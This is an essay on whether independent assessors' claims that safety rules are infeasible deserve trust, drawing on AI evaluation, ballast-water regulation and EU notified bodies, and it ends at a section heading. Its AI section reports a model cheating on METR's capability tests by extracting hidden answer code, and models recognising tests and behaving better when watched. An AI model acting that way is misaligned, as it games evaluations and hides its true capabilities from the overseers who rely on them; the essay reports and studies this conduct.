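# Can independent AI evaluators credibly contest infeasible safety requirements on behalf of industry?

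## What an independent assessor is, and what makes its objection to a rule credible

An independent assessor tests, audits, inspects or certifies a product or company so that others can rely on the result. Laboratories do this for electrical goods, accountants for company accounts, and inspectors for buildings. Regulators rely on such bodies because few governments employ enough specialists to check everything their rules cover. In artificial intelligence (AI), there are two main kinds of assessor. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous capabilities and other risks, and check how strong their safeguards are. Auditors check whether a developer complies with a stated rule or its own published commitments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for a private auditing profession, argues that outside checks would spare the public from relying on companies "grading their own homework" and governments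 from supplying all the expertise. Legislators have begun to agree. Illinois will require large developers to retain an independent auditor from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California has set up a framework for private "independent verification organizations", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

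Suppose a law requires a developer to show, before it releases a model, that the model cannot carry out weeks of software work unaided. The developer hires an assessor to confirm this. The assessor runs its tests, then writes to the regulator that nobody can show this with existing tests and that the requirement should change. The developer, which disliked the requirement from the start, agrees. The assessor's letter may be the best-informed opinion available to the regulator, but it may also be the developer's opinion presented as independent.

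That law is invented, but the testing problem is real. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were excluded. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

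OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that their review changed no conclusions, but says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR was not asking anyone to change a rule. But if a statute had required a numerical measurement, the regulator would have received a plausible claim that it could not be made, from a body that needed the developer's permission to publish.

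### Between the regulator and the target

Scholars usually picture regulation as a relationship between two parties, and *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third. The regulator (R) makes the rule, the target (T) is the company or person it binds, and the regulatory intermediary (I) helps to apply, monitor or interpret it. Assessors are one kind of intermediary, and campaign groups and trade associations can be others.

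Regulators use intermediaries to provide what they lack themselves. Abbott and colleagues name four such things: operational capacity (including access to the regulated party), expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of the people affected. Independence is a matter of degree, and a formally independent body may lose it in practice if it depends on the regulated party for resources. Intermediaries' tasks range from turning vague rules into usable guidance, through training and inspection, to imposing penalties such as withdrawing a product label. They can fail disastrously, as when accredited private auditors certified a Karachi factory shortly before it burned in 2012.

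For claims of infeasibility, the most important part of the model is how information gets back to the regulator. An intermediary learns through its work where a rule is ambiguous, fits local conditions badly or defeats monitoring, and it can report this to the regulator. Targets can also complain, either directly to the regulator (R-I-T-R in the model) or through the intermediary (R-I-T-I-R). When complaints go through the intermediary, it can filter them, which makes the feedback more useful and shields the regulator from direct pressure. It can also amplify them. Abbott and colleagues point out that if the intermediary is independent, the target's message may gain "greater credence and legitimacy". An industry that wants a rule removed therefore has good reason to want an assessor to make the request.

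Capture, in their broad definition, is the domination of one regulatory actor by another, and they describe four forms of it:

- The target dominates the regulator, which is the classical case.
- The target dominates the intermediary, and may then use it to recommend rule changes that suit the target.
- The intermediary dominates the regulator, because it understands better than the regulator does what needs changing.
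- The regulator dominates the intermediary, perhaps to create an illusion of action.

In its narrower and more usual sense, capture means that a regulator or intermediary serves the target's interest instead of the rule's public purpose. This is the worry about the letter in the example. But domination by the regulator is also a concern. An assessor that needs a government licence to operate has a motive to keep quiet about a rule that does not work, so the regulator learns very little from hearing no objections.

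In the basic model, the regulator gives the intermediary its role, but much of what intermediaries do is not formally assigned. Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019), in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*, classify this work by how far a legitimate authority endorses it and how far written procedures specify it. An accredited auditor following a protocol is a "formal" intermediary. Where the authority endorses the intermediary but leaves its method open, they call the work "interpretive". "Alternative" intermediaries, such as think tanks and business associations that issue guidance on a rule, are well organised but have no official mandate. "Emergent" intermediation has neither mandate nor procedure, as when workers protected by a labour code begin to shape how it is applied.

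Bodies move between these categories. Auditors who certify fisheries for the Marine Stewardship Council, a private sustainability scheme, become experts by applying its rules and then influence the rules. Brès and colleagues introduce a study in which large audit firms moved from providing services under labour standards to advising governments on forced labour. The firms used that position to argue for non-binding rules, away from public scrutiny and without liability for their advice. Objections that a rule cannot work tend to take the same informal route. The assessor's mandate covers the checking, but it may well not specify what evidence the assessor must attach, or which clients it must disclose, when it starts to advise on the rule itself.

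Assessors can also soften a rule without objecting to it. The Fair Labor Association, a labour-standards body, requires freedom of association in the Chinese factories its auditors visit. Applying that requirement bluntly could endanger workers, so the auditors decide whether and how to apply it. They may well decide wisely, but an open objection would at least give the rule-maker something to examine.

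### Honest brokers and industry proxies

The study of scientists in politics provides terms for distinguishing advice from disguised lobbying. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a chapter of Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007), refers to four idealised roles, which his later series, also called *The Honest Broker*, explains. The pure scientist does not want to engage with policy. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one. The honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify the choices or add to them. Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who hides advocacy behind a façade of science.

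An assessor that only answers "can your test show this?" is a science arbiter. It becomes a broker in Pielke's sense when it also sets out the regulator's alternatives, such as setting another threshold or date, demanding more access, or measuring something else. For judging objections to rules, it makes sense to treat the two roles as one. Here, an honest broker is an adviser that reports what the evidence allows, including findings its funders dislike, and leaves the choice to those with authority to make it. An industry proxy is an assessor that would call a rule infeasible whether or not it is, because its clients want it to.

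The proxy resembles the stealth advocate, except that it need not be hiding anything. A firm that has listened to its clients' difficulties for twenty years may sincerely believe that the rule is hopeless. Sincerity is therefore a poor test of independence, and so is appearance. FracFocus, a website with strong ties to the oil and gas industry, lets drilling companies disclose the chemicals they use in hydraulic fracturing. According to Brès and colleagues, it imitated the look of government sites, and 22 of the 24 US states with rules on such disclosure endorsed it, despite serious shortcomings in how citizens could use the data.

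Pielke doubts that one person can arbitrate or broker in a heated dispute, since everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He prefers committees with recognised authority and good connections to policy-makers. That is sensible, but his scheme classifies experts by how they affect the range of choices, so a regulator applying it to a commercial assessor must also consider the assessor's financial interests.

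### What "infeasible" can mean

Companies use the word for at least five complaints, and two of the five are not claims of infeasibility at all.

A rule is technically infeasible if no known method achieves what it demands. A rule that a chatbot must never state a falsehood would face this objection today. A single working example refutes the objection, so it is useful to ask whether anyone has met the requirement.

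Verification infeasibility means that no available test can show whether a product meets the rule, even if the product is entirely safe. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) raises this concern about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so outsiders who see only a model's outputs may soon struggle to verify the safety claims on which laws in the European Union, California and New York depend.

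An assessor who objects that a rule is infeasible has to claim that no available test works, not just that the usual one has stopped working. In February 2026, in its published test results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it could no longer use automated benchmarks to rule out certain capabilities relevant to advanced biological weapons. But it still had other kinds of evidence, from trials that compared people working with and without the model and from specialists who probed the model for dangerous help. It concluded from these that the model did not need the next level of safeguards, though it conceded that the margin was narrowing.

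Capacity infeasibility means that there are too few assessors or standards, or too little time, to carry out the checks. If a law requires three hundred audits in a year and the qualified firms can finish eighty, most of those due for an audit will miss the deadline however well they behave. Unlike the other two objections, this one is temporary, because training, money or a postponement will fix the problem.

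A complaint that a rule costs too much is different from a claim that it is impossible to meet. The target can meet the rule and the assessor can check it, but somebody thinks the price is too high. Unclear wording is also a separate complaint. No test can establish that a model is "adequately safe" until someone specifies what it must be safe against and to what degree, so the rule needs better drafting. Either complaint may be fully justified and may be a good reason to amend the rule, but in practice both turn into claims of impossibility. Abbott and colleagues note that when several intermediaries interpret one rule differently, targets may claim that compliance is too costly or even impossible.

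An assessor knows some of the five subjects better than others. Hardly anyone is better placed to speak on verification and capacity, because the assessor runs the tests, knows their error rates and what they miss, and knows its own staff, its waiting list and how long a job takes. It is a useful but limited witness on technical infeasibility. It has seen many targets and can say whether any of them succeeded, but the target's engineers will usually know more about the product. On cost, it can quote the price of an audit, but skill at testing gives it no authority to decide whether a given reduction in risk is worth that price, because the decision weighs one group's money against another group's safety. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, the companion article to their model, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal object to the habit of treating regulation as a technical problem when it is inherently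 normative. They add that its normative character is even clearer when intermediaries have goals of their own.

### Two biases

In many private schemes, and in some public ones, the target pays for its own audit. An assessor that depends on these fees may become too responsive to the target, especially if the target can threaten to hire another assessor. Abbott and colleagues call this "intermediary shopping" and think that professional reputation, rotation of assessors and accreditation can reduce the danger. For the same reason, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Enriching the RIT framework*, stress the importance of who selects the intermediary. Client fees bias assessors towards lighter rules, and so towards calling a strict rule infeasible.

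An assessor's own business, however, gives it a reason to favor rules, because more rules mean more checking to sell. Accountants, rating agencies and standards bodies may press for regulation that raises demand for their services, and may present this as advice on better enforcement. Inspection firms also prefer "desk audits" of documents to site visits, because desk audits cost less and give more consistent results, so they urge regulators to write rules that an auditor can check on paper.

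Both biases favour a rule that requires many audits, each cheap to perform and easy to pass, so on such a rule they do not cancel out. An assessor under both pressures would support keeping the audit, but would say that nobody can verify the demanding measurement and offer a checklist instead. That offer may be honest and even correct, but a proxy with a business to run would make the same one, so it needs the most evidence.

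An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as for fees, though fees are more visible. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have provided the model access and tokens used to run them. Even an unpaid evaluator has something to lose if a developer can deny it access next time.

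This is why a statement against the speaker's interest carries more weight: the speaker has little reason to make it unless it is true. An evaluator makes such a statement when it admits that its test revealed little, since the admission makes its own product look less useful. Apollo Research did roughly this with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intends) without substantial further experiments.

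Here too, it matters whose interests the statement goes against. Apollo Research recommends deeper access for external evaluators, which would burden developers and bring evaluators more work. The recommendation therefore gives little support to the theory that Apollo speaks for industry. The bias to watch for is Apollo's interest in its own business.

### How far an objection should move the regulator

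Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the difference between a broker and a proxy exact. Write $I$ for "the rule is infeasible", $F$ for "the rule is feasible" and $S$ for "the assessor says it is infeasible". Then

$$P(I \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(S \mid I)\,P(I) + P(S \mid F)\,P(F)}$$

The numbers below are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose the regulator begins by thinking it 50% likely that the rule is infeasible.

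| Assessor | Says "infeasible" when the rule is infeasible | Says "infeasible" when the rule is feasible | Regulator's probability of infeasibility after hearing "infeasible" | After hearing "feasible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest broker | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Industry proxy | 95% | 80% | about 54% | 20% |

Out of 200 rules, 100 are infeasible and 100 are feasible. The broker objects to 90 of the infeasible rules and 10 of the feasible ones, so 90 of its 100 objections are right. The proxy objects to 95 of the infeasible rules and 80 of the feasible ones, so 95 of its 175 objections are right, or about 54%. The proxy misses fewer infeasible rules than the broker does, but its objection is nearly worthless as evidence that a rule is infeasible, because it objects to most feasible rules too.

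The last column shows the effect of a statement against interest. When the proxy concedes that a rule can be met, the regulator's estimated probability that the rule is infeasible drops from 50% to 20%, a far larger change than the proxy's objection produces.

The regulator usually does not know whether an assessor is a broker or a proxy. If it thinks the two equally likely, an objection raises the probability that the rule is infeasible to about 67%. The same objection raises the probability that the assessor is a proxy from 50% to about 64%, since proxies object more often. Thirteen proxies, each judging independently, would have to object to move the regulator as far as one broker does. Proxies that share clients do not judge independently, so even a large number of consultation responses can provide very little evidence.

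Publishing evidence makes the proxy's objection more credible even if its motives stay the same. Suppose the proxy has to release its test data and rival laboratories can repeat the work. They could then catch it objecting to feasible rules, so it would do so less often. If it objected to 20 of the 100 feasible rules instead of 80, its objection would raise the regulator's belief that a rule is infeasible from 50% to about 83%, not far below the figure for the broker.

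### Five questions for each case

A regulator cannot look inside an assessor and see a broker or a proxy. It can find out the following.

1. What exactly did the assessor call infeasible? It may have meant the technology, the verification or the capacity, or it may have had a complaint about cost or wording and chosen a stronger word.
2. Who paid the assessor, and who controlled its access, its licence or its right to publish?
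3. What evidence did it publish, and could a hostile expert have checked it?
4. What did the regulator do to the rule? It could have repealed it, delayed it, redrafted it, changed the test or held firm, and an objection about capacity, say, supports a delay much better than it supports repeal.
5. Did later events bear the objection out? This is the hardest to answer, because a successful objection tends to destroy the evidence: once the regulator drops a rule, nobody finds out whether targets could have met it. Capacity claims can also make themselves true, if assessors decline to train staff for checks they expect the regulator to abandon. The clearest answers come from places where a regulator kept the rule, or where another jurisdiction tried it.

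## Ballast water: scientists and test laboratories on a limit too strict to measure

A cargo ship that sails empty takes water into its tanks for stability and pumps it out when it loads again, often across an ocean, along with organisms from the first harbour. Most of these organisms die or fail to breed in the new port, but thousands of ships arrive each year, and the few species that settle are very hard to remove. *Efficacy of Ballast Water Treatment Systems* (Meyer, 2011) lists ballast water among the main sources of foreign species in American waters. Judith Meyer, an ecologist, chaired the panel of scientists who wrote the report for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and federal regulators relied on it when they declined to set much stricter limits on what ships may discharge.

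For years the main safeguard was to exchange ballast water in mid-ocean, which removes about nine tenths of the original organisms on average. In 2004 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, adopted a numerical limit. Each cubic metre of water a ship discharges must contain fewer than 10 living organisms that measure at least 50 micrometres in their smallest dimension (mostly tiny animals). For organisms between 10 and 50 micrometres, the limit is 10 per millilitre. Separate limits apply to a few disease-related bacteria.

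Some American authorities wanted much stricter limits than the IMO's. US negotiators had argued at the IMO for 0.01 large organisms per cubic metre, 1,000 times stricter than the limit it adopted. In 2006 California enacted an interim standard of "no detectable" large organisms and a final standard of zero detectable living organisms of any size. In August 2009 the US Coast Guard proposed to start with the IMO's numbers ("Phase 1") and move to a limit 1,000 times stricter ("Phase 2") if a review found that practicable. Congress considered bills that would have set a limit 100 times stricter than the IMO's.

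A lot of money depended on whether ships could do this. Old Dominion University, where one of the panel's members taught, estimated that treatment equipment would cost an average of around $1 million per ship and cost the industry around $70 billion over ten years.

### What the panel found

EPA was preparing a new discharge permit and asked its Science Advisory Board, a standing body of outside experts, what treatment equipment could achieve. Most of the 21 members of the board's ballast panel were university ecologists and biologists. The others included a marine engineer from a consultancy, two employees of the Naval Research Laboratory and a professor of water engineering. Mario Tamburri came from the Maritime Environmental Resource Center (MERC), a laboratory that tests treatment systems for certification. Andrew Cohen, who ran a research centre on aquatic invasions, and Fred Dobbs of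 Old Dominion University, also members, later criticised the result. No member worked for a shipping line or an equipment maker. A test laboratory has a commercial interest in how regulators define a test, but the panel was advising the regulator, and it is hard to see the panel as the industry's proxy.

The panel identified 51 treatment systems, most of which combined a filter with ultraviolet light, chlorine or another way of killing what the filter misses. It obtained data on 15 and judged the data on nine to be reliable. Three reviewers scored these independently and gave identical scores. Five types of system met the IMO limit. The same five might meet a limit 10 times stricter after feasible modifications. None could meet a limit 100 or 1,000 times stricter, and the panel thought only wholly new designs would.

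That was a claim of technical infeasibility. The panel also claimed verification infeasibility. It wrote that current methods could not test a system against any limit stricter than the IMO's, and that "zero detectable discharge" was "not statistically verifiable".

Nobody being able to measure compliance with a very strict limit is compatible with every system failing it. One living organism in a small sample is evidence that the water exceeds the limit, but an empty sample is only weak evidence that the water meets it.

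### Why a strict limit needs so much water

Let $c$ be the limit, in organisms per cubic metre, $d$ the true density in the discharge and $V$ the volume that the tester samples. Assume that the organisms are scattered at random and independently, so that the position of one reveals nothing about the position of another. The number in the sample then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $dV$, and the probability of finding none is

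$$P(0) = e^{-dV}$$

A tester who finds nothing would like to conclude that $d$ is below $c$. The conclusion is wrong if the water is at or over the limit and the sample happens to be empty. That is most likely when the density sits exactly at the limit, where the probability is $e^{-cV}$. To keep this risk to 5%, the tester needs

$$e^{-cV} \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad V \ge \frac{\ln 20}{c} \approx \frac{3}{c}$$

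The table compares this minimum with the volumes in the test protocol that EPA published in 2010, for organisms of 50 micrometres or more.

| Limit | Organisms per cubic metre | Smallest empty sample that shows compliance, 3/c | Sample volume under EPA's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | 10 | 0.3 m³ | 12 to 60 m³ |
| 10 times stricter | 1 | 3 m³ | 120 to 600 m³ |
| 100 times stricter | 0.1 | 30 m³ | 1,200 to 6,000 m³ |
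| 1,000 times stricter | 0.01 | 300 m³ | 12,000 to 60,000 m³ |

The protocol asks for so much more because $3/c$ covers only the luckiest case. It works only if the count is zero, and a system that runs just under the limit will rarely produce a zero. To give an empty sample nine times out of ten, the system would have to discharge about one twenty-eighth of what the limit allows. The rule also presumes that technicians examine the whole sample and recognise everything in it that is alive. In practice they filter the water down to about a litre of concentrate and look at part of that. (The panel gives a slightly different bound, about 3.7 organisms per cubic metre after an empty sample of one cubic metre. That corresponds to a 2.5% risk of error instead of 5%.)

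American test laboratories typically analysed about 5 cubic metres per test. If technicians examine all of such a sample and find no organisms, they can be 95% confident that the density is below 0.6 per cubic metre, about 17 times lower than the IMO limit. So an ordinary test could have verified the tenfold limit for a very good system. The hundredfold limit would have taken six empty samples, and the thousandfold limit sixty. The panel wrote in its chapter on statistics that measuring the tenfold limit "may be possible", but in its summary it ruled out measuring anything stricter than the IMO's numbers with current methods. The objection that the limits are too strict to measure is much stronger for the thousandfold limit than for the tenfold one.

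Plankton gather in patches, so assuming they are scattered at random makes sampling look more reliable than it is. If the true density is one organism per cubic metre, about 37% of one-cubic-metre samples will be empty when the organisms are scattered at random, and about 79% when they are strongly clumped. Clumping therefore makes an empty sample much weaker evidence of a low density. The best remedy is to draw the sample continuously over the whole discharge, as EPA's protocol requires.

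Another problem with California's final standard was that "zero detectable" came with no sample volume. A one-litre sample with no organisms in it would meet the standard, though by the $3/c$ rule the water could hold up to 3,000 large organisms per cubic metre, 300 times the IMO limit. If the standard instead meant that the discharge must contain no organisms at all, someone would have to examine the entire contents of the tank. Lee and colleagues, whose calculations the panel used, pointed out that a strict limit with poor sampling may let more organisms into a harbour than a lenient limit with good sampling.

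The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the panel's scoring. The panel marked a system as unable to meet the two strictest limits if any test had found a living organism of any size. Suppose a system exactly meets the hundredfold limit, with one large organism in every 10 cubic metres. Ten samples of one cubic metre each have a 63% chance of containing at least one such organism, so this rule would fail the system more often than not. For a system that exactly meets the thousandfold limit, the chance of failing is only about 10%.

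The panel did have repeated evidence, since every system had let live organisms through in at least two separate trials. Phase 2 would also have capped total bacteria at 10 per millilitre, and most of the results showed more bacteria after treatment than before. On that evidence, no ship's equipment in 2011 was close to meeting Phase 2 as the Coast Guard had proposed it.

### California's reviews and the laboratories

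Before a ballast water standard takes effect in California, the State Lands Commission, which enforces the state's ballast rules, must report to the legislature on whether the technology to meet it exists. The Commission's *2010 Assessment of the Efficacy, Availability and Environmental Impacts of Ballast Water* found that at least eight of 46 systems had shown potential to meet the state's standards. Its *2011 Update* noted that Wisconsin's environment department and a Great Lakes working group had reached the same view as EPA's panel about the weakness of the test methods. In 2012 the Commission's staff warned that the inability to test a system against the state's standard "should not be confused" with the system's ability or inability to meet it.

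Marine Link's *California SLC Recommends Delay BWT Standards* (2013) reports that the staff reviewed 75 systems and concluded that none was available to meet all of the state's standards, though gaps in the data made it difficult to tell. The equipment had not necessarily got worse since the earlier finding that systems showed potential, because being available to meet every standard is a higher bar.

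The legislature responded by delaying the standards. A law signed in October 2013 put off the interim standard by two years (SAFETY4SEA, *Letter notice by the California SLC*). In October 2015 California postponed it again, from 2016 to 2020 (Riviera, *California inevitably delays its almost impossible to achieve ballast water treatment standard*). After another review found no suitable technology, a 2019 law moved the interim standard to 2030 and the final one to 2040 (California State Lands Commission, 2021). In the meantime, the state has applied the federal limits since January 2022. It has never formally abandoned the zero standard, and its draft regulations of February 2026 still require "zero detectable living organisms" from 2040 (California State Lands Commission, *Express Terms*, 2026).

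A delay is the natural response to a shortage of equipment, because engineers may overcome the shortage in time. But a delay doesn't fix a standard that specifies no sample volume. That defect will remain in 2040 unless someone rewrites the text.

Some of the test laboratories had a more basic complaint, about the certification system itself. MERC stopped testing altogether. In a statement quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Ballast Water Treatment System Testing Under Fire*, it blamed the lack of "an appropriate standardized approach and sufficient oversight". King (2016), in *Ocean Health and the Economics of Global Ballast Water Regulations*, wanted regulators to retest certified systems and remove the failures from the market. MERC's withdrawal comes close to a statement against interest, since the laboratory gave up its income from testing. But a strict laboratory may lose clients to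 laxer ones anyway, so MERC may have given up less income than it seems. Either way, it was asking for more demanding tests, which a proxy for the equipment makers would be unlikely to do.

### The federal decision and the panel members who changed their minds

The Coast Guard received 662 letters on its proposal and held six public meetings, according to its final rule of 23 March 2012, *Standards for Living Organisms in Ships' Ballast Water Discharged in U.S. Waters*. EPA issued its permit in April 2013. Both agencies adopted the IMO's numbers and cited the panel. They concluded that these were the most stringent standards that treatment systems could "currently safely, effectively, credibly, and reliably meet" (quoted in Laursen, *Scientists Correct Ballast Water Treatment Report*, 2015).

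Laursen's article is about a letter that six of the 21 panel members, including Cohen and Dobbs, sent to the head of EPA. They wrote that one of the report's main conclusions was incorrect. They went back to the same test data, applied the report's own assessment method, and found that some types of treatment had met limits at least 10 times stricter than the IMO's, and in some cases nearly 100 times stricter.

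Cohen had refused to endorse the report, so his signature adds little. The other five had not dissented and were now correcting work that carried their names, which gives the letter a good deal of weight, though the signers were still a minority of the panel.

Jad Mouawad, a consultant on treatment systems, accepted the finding for tests on land but thought it irrelevant to ships. He told Laursen that ships are dirty, and that contamination made even the IMO limit too strict to meet realistically on board. His objection is serious because the systems have to work on ships, but it also counts against the limit that the regulators adopted as reliably achievable. If he and the letter-writers are both right, the panel understated both how well the equipment worked and how hard it was to meet a limit on board.

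EPA's account of the science is more cautious than the reason the agencies gave for their decision. On its page *Vessel Technical Studies*, EPA summarises the panel as finding that some systems may meet the tenfold limit, but that detection methods could not show whether they do. The regulators therefore used this uncertainty as a reason for the weaker limit. That policy may be defensible, because an unenforceable limit creates problems of its own, but being unable to tell whether ships can meet the tenfold limit is different from finding that they cannot.

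The panel had observed that manufacturers seemed to stop improving a system once it passed at the IMO level. If a regulator sets the limit at what can be proven with existing equipment, nobody has a commercial reason to prove more, and later reviews will correctly find that nothing better is for sale. California's repeated findings that no technology was available are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

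Cohen and Dobbs also criticized the certification tests for disease-related bacteria as too easy to pass, in *Failure of the Public Health Testing Program for Ballast Water Treatment Systems* (Cohen and Dobbs, 2015). A meaningful test has to start with water that is over the limit. In 95% of the cases where certifiers had accepted a result as proof that treatment worked, the untreated water already met the limit, so nearly all of those systems would have passed with the power off. The study covers only microbes, so it does not affect the results for larger organisms, and the arithmetic of sample volumes stands whether or not the laboratories tested bacteria properly. But it weakens the regulators' confidence that they could verify the limit they had chosen.

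### A question about ships only

The most important objection is that EPA's questions to the panel were about treatment "onboard vessels". Equipment on a ship has to fit into spare space, run on spare power, survive vibration and rely on a crew with other work to do. A plant on shore has none of these problems. Ships would pump their ballast water to it through pipes or hoses, much as tankers already transfer oil.

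Meyer's panel went beyond its brief and examined this option. Treatment has to remove all but one in 500 large organisms to bring average ballast water down to the IMO limit, and all but one in 500,000 to meet Phase 2. Drinking-water plants combine filtration with disinfection, and the panel judged that several such combinations could achieve the reductions Phase 2 required for smaller organisms, bacteria and viruses, and perhaps for large organisms too. Nobody had tried this on ballast water, which holds a much wider range of life than a reservoir. The panel still thought shore plants appeared technically feasible and would probably be more reliable than shipboard systems.

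A shore plant would also ease the measurement problem. The $3/c$ rule fixes the volume to be sampled, but the water need not all come from one ship on one day. A plant that runs all year could collect its 300 cubic metres in sixty ordinary samples, as long as its performance stayed steady, while an inspector who boards a ship for a few hours could not. The panel also expected monitoring to cost less at a small number of plants than on thousands of ships, most of them foreign-owned.

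The case against shore treatment was mostly practical. No American port had a plant for removing organisms from ballast. A ship that also called at ports without one would still need its own equipment, and would pay for treatment twice. Some ships discharge part of their ballast before reaching the berth, to save time or to cross shallow water. The cost studies were old or covered single regions, and the panel could not agree on how to compare the two approaches. Cohen thought the summary's sentence about ships needing their own equipment anyway was untrue and misleading, and that the panel had not had enough time to discuss it.

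Members also disagreed about why no shore plants existed. Some blamed the IMO convention, which phases in its limit ship by ship instead of port by port, so owners buy equipment for the ship. Others blamed the regulators, who had backed shipboard systems and given ports no reason to expect a limit that only a shore plant could meet. On the second view, the lack of shore plants resulted from the regulators' policy and so could not be used to justify it.

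The panel recommended that EPA fully compare the two approaches and, if shore treatment proved feasible and more effective, use it to judge what limit the available technology could meet. In Pielke's terms, the panel answered its client's factual question as a science arbiter and then added an alternative, as an honest broker does. The agencies relied on its answer to the narrower, factual question.

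Four environmental groups challenged the 2013 permit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit faulted EPA in *NRDC v. EPA* (October 2015, opinion amended that December) for failing to properly consider onshore treatment.

The panel's finding was largely sound for shipboard equipment against the strictest limits but doubtful for the tenfold limit, and it did not cover whether a port could keep foreign organisms out by other means. A claim of infeasibility always depends on which methods are permitted, and whoever writes the assessor's question chooses them. Here the regulator chose them, so the result suited many shipowners even though none had controlled the assessor. A regulator that receives such a claim should check which methods the question excluded as well as who answered it.

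The court's ruling did not produce a stricter limit. In 2018 Congress passed the Vessel Incidental Discharge Act, which told EPA to write new national standards and the Coast Guard to write the regulations that enforce them. EPA published newer certification data in October 2023 and finished its standards in 2024. According to Marine Link, the standards have no force until the Coast Guard issues its regulations, which the Act requires by 8 November 2026. EPA explains that the interim requirements of the 2013 permit, including the IMO's numbers, apply until those regulations are final. In June 2026 the Coast Guard also asked for comments on a retrospective analysis of its 2012 rule, according to Govly's *Coast Guard Requests Public Comment on Ballast Water Discharge Standards Analysis* (2026).

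According to EPA (2024), once enforceable, the new federal standards will repeal certain state discharge requirements. If California's are among them, no ship will ever have to try to meet the state's limit of zero.

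## EU notified bodies: deadlines for medical devices and for high-risk AI

In the European Union (EU), makers of medical devices choose and pay their own assessors, which EU law calls notified bodies. EPA, by contrast, chose the scientists who advised it on ballast water, and no shipowner paid them. From 2021, notified bodies warned that they could not issue the certificates that a new law required before its deadline, and manufacturers said the same. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers roughly four more years. In 2026 it also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some of which need assessment by a notified body.

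### How notified bodies work

A notified body is usually a private company, and sometimes a public institute, that an EU member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. To be designated for medical devices, a body must satisfy its national authority and a joint team of experts from other member states and the European Commission. The process took 842 days on average, according to 2021 data in the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The designation specifies which types of device the body may assess.

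A manufacturer can then hire any body in the EU whose designation covers its product. Only the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages, can go on sale without involving one. Bodies have to publish their fees, and manufacturers routinely compare several quotes, according to *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026) by Team-NB, an association of about four fifths of the notified bodies for devices. By law, a manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new body about earlier refusals and withdrawals. But it can still start with the body it expects to be the most lenient.

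After signing a contract with a manufacturer, the notified body audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking products. It also reads the technical documentation, which includes the clinical evidence. It reads the file on every product for most of the highest-risk devices, and a sample of files for medium-risk devices. It can then issue a certificate, demand changes or refuse. Without the certificate, the manufacturer cannot legally sell the device in the EU. The body returns every year, occasionally without notice, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Its national authority supervises it, partly by watching its auditors at work, and can take away its designation.

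Notified bodies seldom refuse applications, and when they do, it is mostly for procedural reasons. By the end of February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications under the new law, and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and refused 650 applications, according to GMP-Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. These figures come from the *14th NB survey* (2025), which all 51 bodies then designated answered. The most common reasons for refusal were an incomplete application (39%) and a device outside the body's designation (26%), according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how often an assessor turns down an unsafe product, particularly since a manufacturer that expects to fail can withdraw first.

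### The PIP breast implants

Several hundred thousand women worldwide received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel named in its documentation. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never checked PIP's business records, which might have revealed purchases of the wrong silicone, and never had an implant tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

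TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it too. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the old rules gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. A body had to do more only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts have since held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women with PIP implants. Even without collusion, an assessor that looked where its client expected could miss a fraud for ten years.

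The Commission had proposed stricter rules in 2012, and the EU adopted them in April 2017 as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), with a companion law, the IVDR, for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. The MDR demands stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies. It also requires them to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples of the manufacturers' devices.

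The MDR also required every notified body to win a new designation and every device that needed a notified body to get a new certificate, however long it had been on sale. The old certificates would lapse by 26 May 2024 at the latest. The law thus increased the work per device while temporarily reducing the number of assessors.

### The warning about 2024

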